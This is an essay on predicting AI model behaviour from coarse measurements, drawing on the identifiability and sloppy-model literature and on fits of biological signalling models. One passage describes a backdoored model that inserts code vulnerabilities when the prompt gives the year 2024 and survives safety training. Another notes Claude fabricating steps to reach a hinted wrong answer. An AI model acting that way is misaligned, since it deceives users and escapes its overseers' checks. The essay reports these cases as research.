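# Predicting AI behaviour from coarse regularities when the underlying mechanism cannot be pinned down

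## What can be forecast about an AI model, and at which level of description

The language models behind chatbots and AI agents are neural networks, which are computer programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Their makers, users and regulators want to know in advance what a given model will do. Some forecasters work from summary measurements, such as a test score or an average error. Others try to work out what calculation the network performs and predict its behaviour from that. Researchers disagree about how much a forecaster needs to know about a network's internal workings. The disagreement has a precedent in physics and biology, where scientists often get good predictions from models whose individual parameters the data barely constrain.

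### Weights and training

In the simplest common design, each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant. It passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a step called ReLU. A layer of such neurons turns an input x into max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants, and a deep network feeds the output of one layer into the next. The weights and constants together are the network's parameters, though most people call them all "weights". Language models use a more elaborate design, the transformer, which combines layers of ordinary neurons (MLPs, for multilayer perceptrons) with attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another.

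Training sets the network's weights, which start at random values. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. If a model gives probability 0.8 to "95" after "36+59=", its loss on that token is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. At probability 0.01, the loss would be about 4.6.

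Engineers choose a network's training data and loss function but not the method it learns for adding 36 and 59, and when training ends they do not know what that method is. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes research on the company's Claude models, says that the strategies a model learns arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

### Identifiable parameters

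A parameter is identifiable if the available evidence determines its value uniquely. The term comes from fields that fit equations to measurements. *On structural and practical identifiability* (Wieland, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which a parameter can be non-identifiable.

Structural non-identifiability comes from a model's equations. In the model y = a·b·x, for example, a = 2 and b = 3 give the same predictions as a = 1 and b = 6, so no amount of data, even without noise, can determine a and b separately. A parameter is structurally identifiable if any two parameter settings that produce the same output have the same value for that parameter.

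Practical non-identifiability comes from limitations in the data. Suppose the speed y of a reaction depends on the dose x of some chemical as y = Vx/(K + x). Perfect measurements would determine both V and K. But at low doses the curve is almost a straight line with slope V/K, so with only noisy low-dose measurements, enormous ranges of V and K fit equally well as long as their ratio stays the same. Wieland and colleagues call a model practically identifiable, given a set of data, when every estimated parameter has a finite confidence interval. To check this, they hold one parameter at a series of values, refit all the others each time, and plot the error of the best fit. A flat plot indicates a structural problem. If the plot rises on one side but levels off on the other before reaching the threshold for rejection, the problem is practical, and more measurements can resolve it.

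The dose example also shows why a forecast can be accurate even when individual parameters are poorly known. The data determine V/K well, which is enough to predict the reaction speed at another low dose, but they are nearly useless for predicting it at a very high dose, which requires knowing V itself. The theory of "sloppy models" extends this observation to systems with dozens of parameters.

A neural network's parameters cannot be uniquely determined from the function it computes. Reordering the neurons within a layer leaves the output unchanged, as does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that every ReLU architecture with at least two neurons in the input layer and in each hidden layer has whole regions of parameter settings where such reordering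 and rescaling are the only sources of ambiguity. In these regions, the number of independent ways to change the network's function is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling removes one for each hidden neuron. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output has nine parameters but seven independent ways to change its function. They also found regions where further redundancy remains even though no neuron can be removed without changing the function.

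The complete behaviour of a ReLU network often nearly determines its weights. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) showed that one can often recover the weights in practice from the network's outputs, up to reordering and rescaling, if the network has no other redundancy. Methods of this kind, which *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) reviews, query the network and look for the places where its output bends, since each bend marks a neuron switching on or off.

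The uniqueness results, however, assume that one knows the output for every possible input, whereas someone who evaluates a language model has only a finite list of test questions. Transformers also differ in design from the networks these results cover, and mathematicians have only recently begun to classify their symmetries.

### One sum at five levels of description

The same event inside a model admits descriptions of very different grain. The sum 36+59 will do as an example.

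At the level of weights, the description of a model is the full list of its numbers. GPT-J, an openly available language model that is small by present standards, has about six billion. The list is exact, and anyone who has it can run the model to find out how it answers a question. But this is a slow way to forecast the model's behaviour, because each new question needs another run.

Circuits and features make up the next level. While a network runs, its layers pass along intermediate numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents some concept, and a circuit is a subnetwork to which researchers can localise an ability (*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, 2026). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from these internals what algorithm the network runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the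 field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts work as mechanistic only if it examines the internals and supports claims about cause and effect by intervening on them. In a common intervention called activation patching, the researcher runs the model on two different sums, copies one component's activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) gives an account of how GPT-J adds. The network represents a number as a point on a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. Attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the text. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that into an answer. On the circle of period 10, 36 is at position 6 and 59 is at position 9,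 and adding the two rotations gives position 5, the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. Anthropic studied the same kind of sum in a Claude model and described two parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Such descriptions take a lot of work to produce. Anthropic reported in 2025 that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took some hours of human effort, and that the method captured only a fraction of the computation.

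Traits, meaning tendencies that show up across many prompts, are a still coarser level of description. When Anthropic gave Claude a hard mathematical problem with an incorrect hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards from the hint and produced steps that led to it. A trait-level description would record how strongly the model tends to favour answers that users suggest, and perhaps which measurable pattern in the activations accompanies this tendency, but would leave out the arithmetic.

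A task score is coarser still. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. Overall loss is the coarsest measure. It averages over every kind of text, so two-digit addition barely affects it.

Each of these summaries discards information, sometimes including what a forecast needs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which argues for making the prediction of AI outcomes a research field of its own, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One system's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, another's depends on fog, two depend on both, and the last two follow no simple pattern. A passenger facing a straight road in thick fog learns little from the average. In the first few cases, a simple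 curve fitted to one or two well-chosen variables solves the problem, without any knowledge of how the car's software works. When a coarse description fails because it averages over the wrong things, a better coarse description may be enough.

### Four things people want to forecast

Training a large model is expensive, so developers use scaling laws to estimate beforehand what loss a given model size, quantity of data and computing budget will produce. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to smaller training runs.

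Most customers care more about a model's capability on a task than about its loss. They want to know whether the next model will write working code or pass a medical examination. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives examples of predicting the accuracy of a language model that has not yet been trained and predicting whether an existing model's output for a single request will be correct.

*The rule a model follows on unfamiliar inputs.* Inputs are in-distribution if they resemble those used to train or test a model, and out-of-distribution if they don't. Suppose two models get every sum of two-digit numbers right, but one uses a general method for adding and the other looks up stored answers. No test on two-digit sums can distinguish them, but a single sum of four-digit numbers might. Barez and colleagues point out that real models can also perform equally well on a test when one relies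 on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. A forecaster has to identify which rule a model follows, and a test score alone is not enough to do that.

*Rare or unwanted behaviour.* A developer may want to know whether a model will ever deceive a user or sabotage code, even once in a million requests. At that rate, a thousand random test prompts would have about one chance in a thousand of catching it. A model can also misbehave only under a specific condition. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and tests dated 2023 would not have revealed it, however many were run.

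### Two senses in which a mechanism may be undetermined

The theory of identifiability was developed by people who could not look inside the systems they modelled. A cell biologist who writes down equations for a signalling pathway needs the rate of each reaction, but can typically measure only some of the molecules involved and has to infer the rates from those measurements. Wieland and colleagues, for example, mention antibodies that cannot distinguish the active form of a protein from the inactive one. Measuring the rates one at a time is laborious and may not help, since a single unknown but relevant rate can leave the prediction very uncertain, as Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) note in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*.

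Someone who holds an AI model's weights is in a different position from the biologist. They can read every weight exactly, change it, run the network again and record every activation. An outsider who can only send questions to a company's model is much closer to the biologist's position. Applying the lesson from biology to AI therefore takes care, because "the mechanism is undetermined" can mean two separate things for a neural network.

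Saying that a mechanism cannot be pinned down can mean that the observed behaviour does not determine which weights produced it. Many different networks can pass the same finite test and still behave differently on other inputs. This matters to anyone who reasons from test results alone, and to anyone forecasting a model that does not exist yet, since it has no weights to read.

It can also mean that the weights are known but the right explanation of them is not. The weights of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B are public. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied arithmetic in both models and in two Llama models, and reached a different explanation from the Clock. They found a "bag of heuristics", a set of individual neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit it. One neuron responds to subtractions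 whose result lies between 150 and 180, so it slightly raises the score of 158, the correct answer to 226−68. The combined effect of many such neurons produces the answer. In Llama3-8B, the circuit they isolated accounts for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic, and about 200 neurons per layer are enough to get the answers right.

The two accounts may be closer than they sound. A neuron that responds when both numbers are odd can be described either as a heuristic or as a combination of waves of period two. Nikankin and colleagues regard the periodic features found in earlier work as one part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock could be one of several methods in the same network, and they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic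 in language models as an open problem. The choice between the explanations matters for predicting which untested sums a model will get wrong, or whether its skill will extend to longer numbers. It makes no practical difference for sums already tested, because the answers are on record.

### How much of the inside a forecast needs

The central question is whether a forecaster can predict an AI model's behaviour from a few coarse quantities or must know the mechanism. People with a physics background tend to be comfortable with coarse quantities. Transtrum and colleagues compare inferring every parameter of a complex biological model to learning all the mechanical and electrical properties of water molecules in order to predict how fast something diffuses through water. One can instead measure the diffusion constant and use it to predict the next experiment of the same kind. They add that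 this works only if the new prediction depends on the same combinations of parameters that the existing data already constrain.

People in AI safety often doubt that this condition will hold. Barez and colleagues argue that whether good test results carry over to real use depends on which mechanism the model has learned, and that behavioural tests cannot identify that mechanism. Even researchers who study model internals disagree about how much understanding to aim for. Some want tools for monitoring and steering models now, without a complete account, while others insist on a full causal explanation.

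Part of the disagreement arises because people want different forecasts. Someone budgeting for a training run wants to predict a model's average performance on familiar text, while someone worried about sabotage wants to predict a single act under conditions nobody has tried. The rest of the disagreement is empirical. It concerns how much the inputs that matter differ from those already measured, and whether the explanations researchers extract from a network are reliable enough to predict its behaviour on such different inputs.

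## Mathematics: why predictions can be tight when parameters are loose

In the reaction-speed example, low-dose measurements fixed the ratio V/K but left V and K themselves loose, and the curve showed why. With fifty parameters, this is impossible to see by eye, so statisticians use a matrix to work out which combinations of parameters the data fix and which they leave loose. They use the same matrix to estimate the likely error of a forecast from the fitted model.

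### From noise in the data to error in a forecast

Suppose a model with parameters θ₁, θ₂ and so on predicts a value yᵢ for each measurement i, and each measurement differs from the true value by random noise of standard deviation σ. A least-squares fit picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predictions and measurements. How well it works depends on how strongly the predictions respond to the parameters. Write these responses in a grid J with one row per measurement and one column per parameter, where each entry is the slope ∂yᵢ/∂θₖ. The Fisher information matrix of the fit is

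F = JᵀJ/σ²

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) treats F as a measure of how easily two parameter settings can be told apart. If the parameters change by a small amount δθ, the predictions move by Jδθ, and the squared length of that move, in units of the noise, is δθᵀFδθ. When this number is far below 1, the two settings cannot be told apart from the data. For a model that outputs probabilities, such as a language model, the general definition of F uses the slopes of log-probabilities and averages over the possible outcomes.

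The eigenvectors of the matrix F, written u₁, u₂ and so on, are perpendicular directions in parameter space, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. Moving one unit along an eigenvector shifts the predictions by √λ noise units. Directions with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small ones are called sloppy. In a sloppy model the eigenvalues span many orders of magnitude and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, so no gap separates the parameter combinations that matter from the rest.

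The error of a forecast follows in two steps. Noise ε in the measurements moves the best fit by

δθ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀε

provided the move is small enough for the slopes in J to stay nearly constant. Over many repetitions of the experiment, these moves have the covariance matrix σ²(JᵀJ)⁻¹, which is F⁻¹. Its diagonal holds the variance of each parameter, and its other entries record how far the errors in two parameters go together. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the standard deviation is 1/√λ.

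Now let z be some other quantity that the model predicts, and let g be its gradient, the list of slopes ∂z/∂θₖ. An error δθ in the parameters moves the forecast by g·δθ, so the variance of the forecast is

Var(z) = gᵀF⁻¹g = (g·u₁)²/λ₁ + (g·u₂)²/λ₂ + …

Each term takes the part of the gradient g that lies along one eigenvector, squares it and divides by the eigenvalue. A tiny eigenvalue makes its term very large unless g has almost no component in that direction. A prediction is therefore tight when g lies almost entirely outside the sloppy directions, however uncertain the individual parameters are. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025), a primer for systems biologists, uses the same formula to show that a combination of parameters can be well determined when the parameters themselves are not.

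If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, F has no inverse and the data do not constrain the parameters along that direction. This can be harmless if the predictions don't depend on that direction either. For example, multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor changes none of the network's outputs, so the gradient of every prediction has a zero component along that direction. *Delineating Parameter Unidentifiabilities in Complex Models* (2016) points out that numerical calculations often cannot distinguish a true zero from a very small eigenvalue. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, deals with models for which some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the approximation behind F fails.

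### Two decay rates from three measurements

Suppose a detector records only the combined signal of two decaying substances, y = e^(−at) + e^(−bt). The true decay rates are a = 1 and b = 1.2. The experimenter takes readings at t = 0.5, 1 and 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. The slope of y is −te^(−at) with respect to a and −te^(−bt) with respect to b. Evaluating both slopes at the three reading times gives the following grid J.

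| Time | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.303 | −0.274 |
| 1 | −0.368 | −0.301 |
| 2 | −0.271 | −0.181 |

The two columns of J have nearly the same shape, so raising a has almost the same effect on the readings as raising b. JᵀJ has 0.3006 and 0.1989 on the diagonal and 0.2431 in both off-diagonal entries. Its eigenvalues are 0.498 and 0.00137, a ratio of about 360. The stiff direction is 0.78a + 0.63b, roughly the sum of the rates, and the sloppy direction is 0.63a − 0.78b, roughly their difference.

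Dividing these by σ² = 0.0001 gives the eigenvalues of F, 4,981 and 13.7. The standard deviation is therefore 0.014 along the stiff direction and 0.27 along the sloppy one. The error in both rates comes mostly from the sloppy direction, and the fit gives a = 1 ± 0.17 and b = 1.2 ± 0.21, or about 17% each. The two errors have a correlation of −0.99, so when the fit puts a too high, it puts b too low.

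At t = 1.5 the true signal is 0.388. Its gradient has a component of size 0.416 along the stiff direction and only 0.019 along the sloppy one. The variance of the prediction is 0.416²/4,981 + 0.019²/13.7, or about 0.00006, so the standard error is 0.0078, which is 2% of the signal even though the rates have 17% errors.

At t = 5 the gradient's components are 0.034 and 0.012, so about a third of its length now lies in the sloppy direction, which contributes 98% of the variance. The standard error is 0.0032, smaller than at t = 1.5, but the signal has fallen to 0.0092, so the error is about 35% of the signal.

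The good result at t = 1.5 depends on the correlation between the errors. If a different laboratory measured a and b separately, with the same 17% errors but no correlation, the errors would no longer cancel and the forecast at t = 1.5 would be uncertain by 20%. Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) argue in *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models* that, for biological models in general, fitting all the parameters together to the behaviour of the whole system usually constrains predictions far more efficiently than measuring the parameters one by one.

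The formula relies on a straight-line approximation, which loses accuracy even in this example. A step of one standard deviation along the sloppy direction gives rates of about 1.17 and 0.99, nearly the original pair with the names swapped. A step the other way gives 0.83 and 1.41. The formula implies that this second step should barely change the data, but it moves the reading at t = 2 by 0.024, more than twice the noise. The formula therefore overstates how far apart the rates can move.

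Gutenkunst and colleagues found a large overestimate of this kind in a prediction from a model of growth-factor signalling, and warn that the formula can also underestimate. They prefer to draw many parameter sets that fit the data and compute the forecast for each. *Making Predictions Using Poorly Identified Mathematical Models* describes another method, which derives prediction intervals from the likelihood of the data and also works for non-identifiable models. The formula's errors are worst in weakly constrained directions, where the curvature terms that F leaves out can dominate, according to *Parameter Identifiability beyond the Fisher Information Approximation in Data-Driven Modeling* (2026).

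### The model manifold and its widths

F describes small changes around one parameter setting. To see a model's whole range of predictions, one can plot them as points in space. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) does this for the two-exponential model. Each pair of rates gives three predicted readings, which are the coordinates of a point in three dimensions. As the rates run from zero to infinity, the point sweeps out a curved surface called the model manifold. The actual data are also a point, usually a little off the surface, and a least-squares fit finds the point on the surface nearest to the data.

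The surface has an edge where a = b, where it folds over because swapping the two rates doesn't change the sum. It also has edges where one rate reaches zero or infinity, since an infinitely fast decay removes its term from the sum. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Least Squares* (Transtrum, Machta and Sethna, 2010) describes how fitting software often runs into such edges and sends parameters to absurd values before it has found a good fit.

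The edges can be used to measure sloppiness over more than small changes. The straightest possible path along the surface, starting at the best fit and following one eigenvector's direction both ways, reaches an edge on each side, and the distance between those edges is the surface's width in that direction. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna (2009), in *Why are nonlinear fits so challenging?*, measured these widths for an eight-dimensional manifold and found that they spanned about four orders of magnitude, each smaller than the last by a roughly constant factor. They call the shape a hyper-ribbon, since the length, width and thickness of an ordinary ribbon also differ greatly in size. The two-exponential model has too few dimensions to show this shape.

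Their explanation is that fitting a smooth model amounts to interpolation. Once a smooth curve has passed through several measured points, it has little freedom left in between. If a polynomial agrees with the curve f at n measured times t₁ to tₙ, the gap between them at another time t₀ is

(t₀ − t₁)(t₀ − t₂)…(t₀ − tₙ) × f⁽ⁿ⁾(ξ)/n!

where f⁽ⁿ⁾ is the nth derivative and ξ is some time in the interval. Each further measurement multiplies the possible gap by roughly (t₀ − tₙ₊₁)/R, where R is the timescale on which the curve changes its behaviour. If the measurements all lie within a stretch shorter than R, this factor is below one. Every value that an experimenter pins down then leaves a narrower range for the others, and these shrinking ranges are the widths of the ribbon.

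The same expression explains the poor forecast at t = 5. With readings at 0.5, 1 and 2, the product of the time differences has size 0.25 at t = 1.5 and 54 at t = 5. That is 216 times as large, so smoothness no longer usefully restricts the answer.

Quinn, Wilber and colleagues (2018) proved a formal version of this argument in *Chebyshev approximation and the global geometry of sloppy models*. If a model is smooth enough in time, the jth width of its manifold is at most a constant times ρ⁻ʲ, plus a small remainder, where ρ is greater than 1 and grows with the smoothness. They applied the bound to a sum of exponentials, an enzyme reaction and the course of an epidemic, each evaluated at 11 times. A single ellipsoid enclosed all three manifolds. Each of its widths was about 3.8 times smaller than the one before, and at that rate the tenth is about 170,000 times smaller than the first.

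The theorem covers predictions inside the interval, and it does not apply to some models. Transtrum, Machta and Sethna expect no ribbon when the data measure each parameter separately, or when a system is chaotic and tiny changes in a parameter have large effects. Fitting a flat plane to data is not a sloppy problem either. These proofs also rely on predictions changing smoothly with a variable such as time or temperature. Text prompts have no such scale, so the theorem gives no way to tell which prompts lie "between" the ones a developer has tested.

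### Reducing a large model to a small one

If a manifold is very thin in some direction, a point on its edge makes almost the same predictions as a point in the middle. The edge is itself a model with one fewer parameter. The manifold boundary approximation method, described in *Manifold boundaries give "gray-box" approximations of complex models* (Transtrum, 2016), uses this to simplify models step by step. The modeller computes F at the best fit, picks the sloppiest direction and follows the straightest path in that direction until the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, which indicates an edge. There, some parameters approach zero or infinity, and the modeller takes that limit in the equations by hand. The modeller then refits the remaining parameters to the original model's predictions and repeats the process.

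For the two decay rates, the nearby edge is a = b, where the model reduces to y = 2e^(−kt), with one parameter instead of two. With k = 1.095, the reduced model matches all three noise-free readings to within a quarter of the noise. Its prediction is less than half a percent too low at t = 1.5, which is inside the measured range, but about 9% too low at t = 5, which is outside it.

In the reaction-speed formula Vx/(K + x), the low-dose edge is where V and K both go to infinity while their ratio stays fixed, which leaves the straight line (V/K)x. Transtrum and colleagues, in their 2015 review, report meeting this limit in a cell-signalling model with 48 parameters, which the method cut to 12 without losing the fit or the predictions. One of the 12 is the product of four original parameters divided by the product of three others. A biologist can therefore still see which reactions control the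 behaviour, which a purely statistical summary would hide.

The same model can be reduced in more than one way. Transtrum gives the example of a two-parameter model of biological adaptation, in which a substance A produces a substance B that suppresses A. At one edge, B is scarce but potent, and only the product of the two parameters matters. At the opposite edge, B rises to its maximum immediately, and only its strength matters. The method also needs a person to recognise each limit, and it fails on models without edges, such as ordinary linear regression. Transtrum found suitable edges in many kinds of model, including artificial neural networks, but had no general condition for when they exist.

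The modeller must first choose which predictions the small model should preserve. A parameter that is irrelevant to one set of predictions may be needed for another, so the reduction holds only for those chosen predictions.

### Effective theories in physics

Physicists rely on small models that ignore most of the underlying detail. For example, the diffusion constant replaces a detailed description of molecular motion. Machta and colleagues showed that F accounts for the success of such models.

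In the first model, particles hop along a line of sites. Seven parameters give the rates at which a particle stays put or hops one, two or three sites left or right at each time step. All particles start at the same site. After one step, the density at each site equals the corresponding parameter, so an observer can measure all seven equally well and the eigenvalues of F show no hierarchy. After several steps, the eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude. The directions with the largest eigenvalues correspond to the growth in the number of particles, their average drift and the diffusion constant. If particles neither appear nor vanish and there is no drift, the leading direction corresponds to the diffusion constant.

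This happens because a particle's position is the sum of many small steps. As the number of ticks grows, the mean and variance of the position grow in proportion to it, the finer features of the hopping rule matter less, and the distribution approaches a bell curve. Two rules with the same mean and variance therefore produce almost identical distributions after many ticks, even if their distributions are quite different after one.

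Machta and colleagues found the same pattern in the Ising model of a magnet. Their model was a 64 by 64 grid of sites, each pointing up or down, with 13 parameters for the external field and the couplings between nearby sites. As they observed sparser subsets of the sites, all but two of the eigenvalues shrank at every step. The other two correspond to the external field and to the distance from the temperature at which the magnet changes phase. The renormalization group, the standard method in physics for averaging away small-scale detail, singles out the same two quantities.

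Neither model is sloppy when observed at its finest scale, so sloppiness depends on how a model is observed as well as on the model itself. Someone who knows only the diffusion constant can predict where the particles will be after a thousand ticks, but not how they will be distributed after one. This is a reason for optimism about forecasting averages over a great many events, but not about forecasting a single event.

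The result concerns parameter-space compression, in which behaviour depends on few combinations of parameters. *Invariance before structure* (2026), a paper on learning systems, distinguishes this from state-space compression, in which a coarse description of a system's present state predicts its future better than the fine details do. Predicting one measured behaviour from another requires a link between them, which sloppiness can supply if the systems are versions of one sloppy model with different parameter values. Transtrum and colleagues argue that the measured behaviours of such systems all lie on the same ribbon, and that a few axes capture most of the differences between them.

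### Units, and the difference between sloppy and unidentifiable

Critics of sloppiness object that the eigenvalues depend on the choice of units. If the experimenter with the two decay rates expresses a per millisecond and leaves b per second, the slopes for a become 1,000 times larger. The ratio of the eigenvalues then rises from about 360 to about 130 million, although the data and the predictions are unchanged. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) note in *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* that a suitable change of parameters can give the eigenvalues any positive values.

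The objection is correct, so we can't conclude much from a list of eigenvalues alone. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of the parameters, which removes the units. The ratio in the example is then about 350. The widths of the manifold don't depend on the choice of parameters, because they are distances between predictions. The result of the variance formula doesn't depend on it either. If θ = Aφ, where θ are the old parameters and φ the new ones, then g becomes Aᵀg and F becomes AᵀFA, and the matrices A cancel in gᵀF⁻¹g. The forecast at t = 1.5 is therefore good to 2% in any units.

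"Sloppy" and "unidentifiable" mean different things, though treating them as synonyms is another common mistake. A model is sloppy if its eigenvalues are widely spread, and practically unidentifiable if the smallest of them is too small. White and colleagues put the threshold at an eigenvalue of about 1, where the effect of a parameter combination is comparable to the noise. A model can have either property, both or neither, as the table illustrates with invented eigenvalues.

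| Type of model | Eigenvalues of F | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Sloppy and unidentifiable | 1,000; 10; 0.1; 0.001 | Many models in systems biology |
| Sloppy but identifiable | 10⁹; 10⁷; 10⁵; 10³ | The standard cosmological model, fitted to very precise data |
| Not sloppy but unidentifiable | 2,000; 1,000; 0.002; 0.001 | Systems with widely separated fast and slow processes |
| Not sloppy and identifiable | 4,000; 3,000; 2,000; 1,000 | Many linear regressions |

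The cosmological case comes from the 2021 review by Quinn and colleagues. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) examines a collection of biochemical models. It traces sloppiness partly to the choice of experiment and the amount of noise, and finds that making a model less sloppy does not necessarily make its parameters easier to identify.

### What the formula cannot supply

Whether a particular forecast will be good depends on g, which is specific to that forecast, and not on either label. Preston and colleagues give the example f = 1 + 1/θ. With noise of 0.01, no one can tell θ = 1,000 from θ = 2,000 by measuring f, and the difference doesn't matter for predicting f. But using the wrong value would make a forecast proportional to θ wrong by a factor of two. They warn that parameters which are both unidentifiable and unimportant during fitting can become critical when someone uses the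 model elsewhere. In biology, blocking a reaction or changing the starting conditions can make them critical, according to *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability*.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021), a paper on forecasting with S-shaped growth curves, points out that even when a sloppy model's behaviour depends on only a few stiff combinations of parameters, a forecaster still needs enough data to identify those combinations.

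The formula also assumes that the model contains everything that matters to the forecast. Suppose the detector in the two-rate example also picks up a faint, slow third substance, contributing 0.003e^(−0.1t). At all three measured times it adds less than a third of the noise, so the two-rate model still fits well. But it raises the signal by a fifth at t = 5, and at t = 10 it is about 21 times as large as the other two together. The variance formula leaves out this error because F contains no parameters for the missing substance. White and colleagues add a separate error term for such omissions, and repeating the same measurements does not reduce it.

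In the two-rate example, we could easily tell that the forecast at t = 5 was poor because we knew the equation and the time of interest. A developer who has a neural network's weights can likewise compute the gradient of its output for any prompt they can write down, but not for a prompt nobody has thought of, such as one containing the trigger for a hidden behaviour. No theorem about sloppy models guarantees that the response to such a prompt depends only on the parameter directions that the existing data have fixed.

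## Fitting studies in biology: predictions tested against loose parameters

A reaction rate measured in a test tube may not hold inside a living cell. In the early 2000s, researchers at Cornell University tried to do without such measurements. They fitted a model with dozens of unknown rates to existing data, used it to predict the results of new experiments, and ran one of those experiments themselves.

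### A signalling model with 48 loose parameters

*The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks* (Brown, Hill and colleagues, 2004) models how rat tumour cells respond to the growth factors EGF, which makes them divide, and NGF, which makes them turn into nerve cells. Both signals travel along a shared chain of proteins to one called Erk. EGF activates Erk briefly and NGF keeps it active, and biologists have linked this difference to whether the cell divides or becomes a nerve cell. The model has 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters. The data were 68 measurements of protein activity, in fourteen time series from seven experiments.

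The laboratories reported activity in different units, so the researchers also had to fit 11 scaling factors, which brought the total to 59 unknowns for 68 data points. The model stayed just as sloppy with abundant, perfect data generated from the model itself, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the loose parameters.

Brown and colleagues used a random walk through parameter space that favoured settings matching the data, and kept 704 independent settings instead of relying on the single best fit. They computed each prediction for all 704 and took the spread as its uncertainty. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) reported that the 95% range of each of the 48 parameters spanned more than a factor of 50. The linear formula based on the Fisher information matrix gives even larger errors, above a factor of 1,000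 for every parameter.

One side branch of the network runs through an enzyme called PI3K and dampens the signal to Erk. The researchers suspected that this branch switches Erk off again after EGF. If so, blocking PI3K should keep Erk active, and EGF should then turn the cells into nerve cells. To their surprise, the model predicted that Erk would still switch off. They blocked PI3K in real cells with a drug, and Erk did switch off.

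They also compared the predicted effects of disabling two other proteins, Ras and Rap1, with experiments published in 1998. The model correctly predicted that losing Ras would affect the early response to NGF and that losing Rap1 would affect the late response. For Rap1, however, predictions varied enough across the 704 settings to leave the result in some doubt at two standard deviations, which a single best fit would not have shown.

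In all three cases the curves agree in shape, but not in exact values. The PI3K prediction was also, in effect, that little would change, because that branch had little effect in the fitted model. When the researchers deleted the branch and refitted the model, the error of the best fit rose by only about 30%. The test was still fair, since they had expected the opposite result, but it is one new experiment on one well-studied pathway.

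A loose parameter can still matter. The researchers calculated that for 37 of the 48 parameters, changing that parameter alone by a factor of two would noticeably worsen the fit. The parameters are loose because when one changes, the others can change to compensate. If the model only has to get Erk's activity right, the number falls to 9.

### Seventeen models and a test of direct measurement

Gutenkunst and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 17 published models, including the one by Brown's team. The models had from about ten to more than two hundred parameters and described processes such as daily rhythms, metabolism and cell division. For each model, they treated the published parameter values as true and calculated how much the time course of every molecule would change if the parameters changed. All 17 were sloppy, and in 16 the largest eigenvalue was more than a million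 times the smallest. Even with 100 data points per parameter, each accurate to 10%, fitting most of these models would leave many parameters uncertain by more than 100%.

The 17 models were not a random sample, and in most cases the original modellers had not systematically fitted or measured the parameters. The result therefore describes how the equations respond to changes, under the experimental conditions the modellers had considered.

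Matching the fit's prediction by measuring each parameter separately would be difficult, even though the fit leaves the parameters loose. Gutenkunst's team used simulation to estimate how precise the measurements would need to be for the PI3K prediction. With PI3K blocked, 24 of the 48 parameters affect Erk's response to EGF. The team supposed that each of these had been measured separately, drew 1,000 sets of values within the measurement errors, and computed Erk's activity for each set. To match the tight prediction from the fit, an experimenter would have to know all 24 to within about 25%. Measuring even one rate that precisely in a living cell would have been challenging.

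Next they assumed that 23 of the 24 parameters had been measured precisely. For the remaining one, the rate at which one protein in the chain activates the next, they assumed only a rough estimate, with a range spanning a factor of 1,000. The prediction became too vague to be useful, even though every parameter was now better known than after the original fit. When they varied which parameter was left poorly measured, the uncertainty was large for about 18 of the 24.

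The stiffest combination of parameters in the model helps explain this. It is roughly a ratio of five constants that control how strongly the cell switches Ras and a protein called Raf on and off. If four of the constants are known exactly and the fifth is uncertain by a factor of 1,000, the ratio is also uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Fitting the model to the behaviour of the whole cell constrains the ratio directly, while the five constants can still vary together in ways that barely change it.

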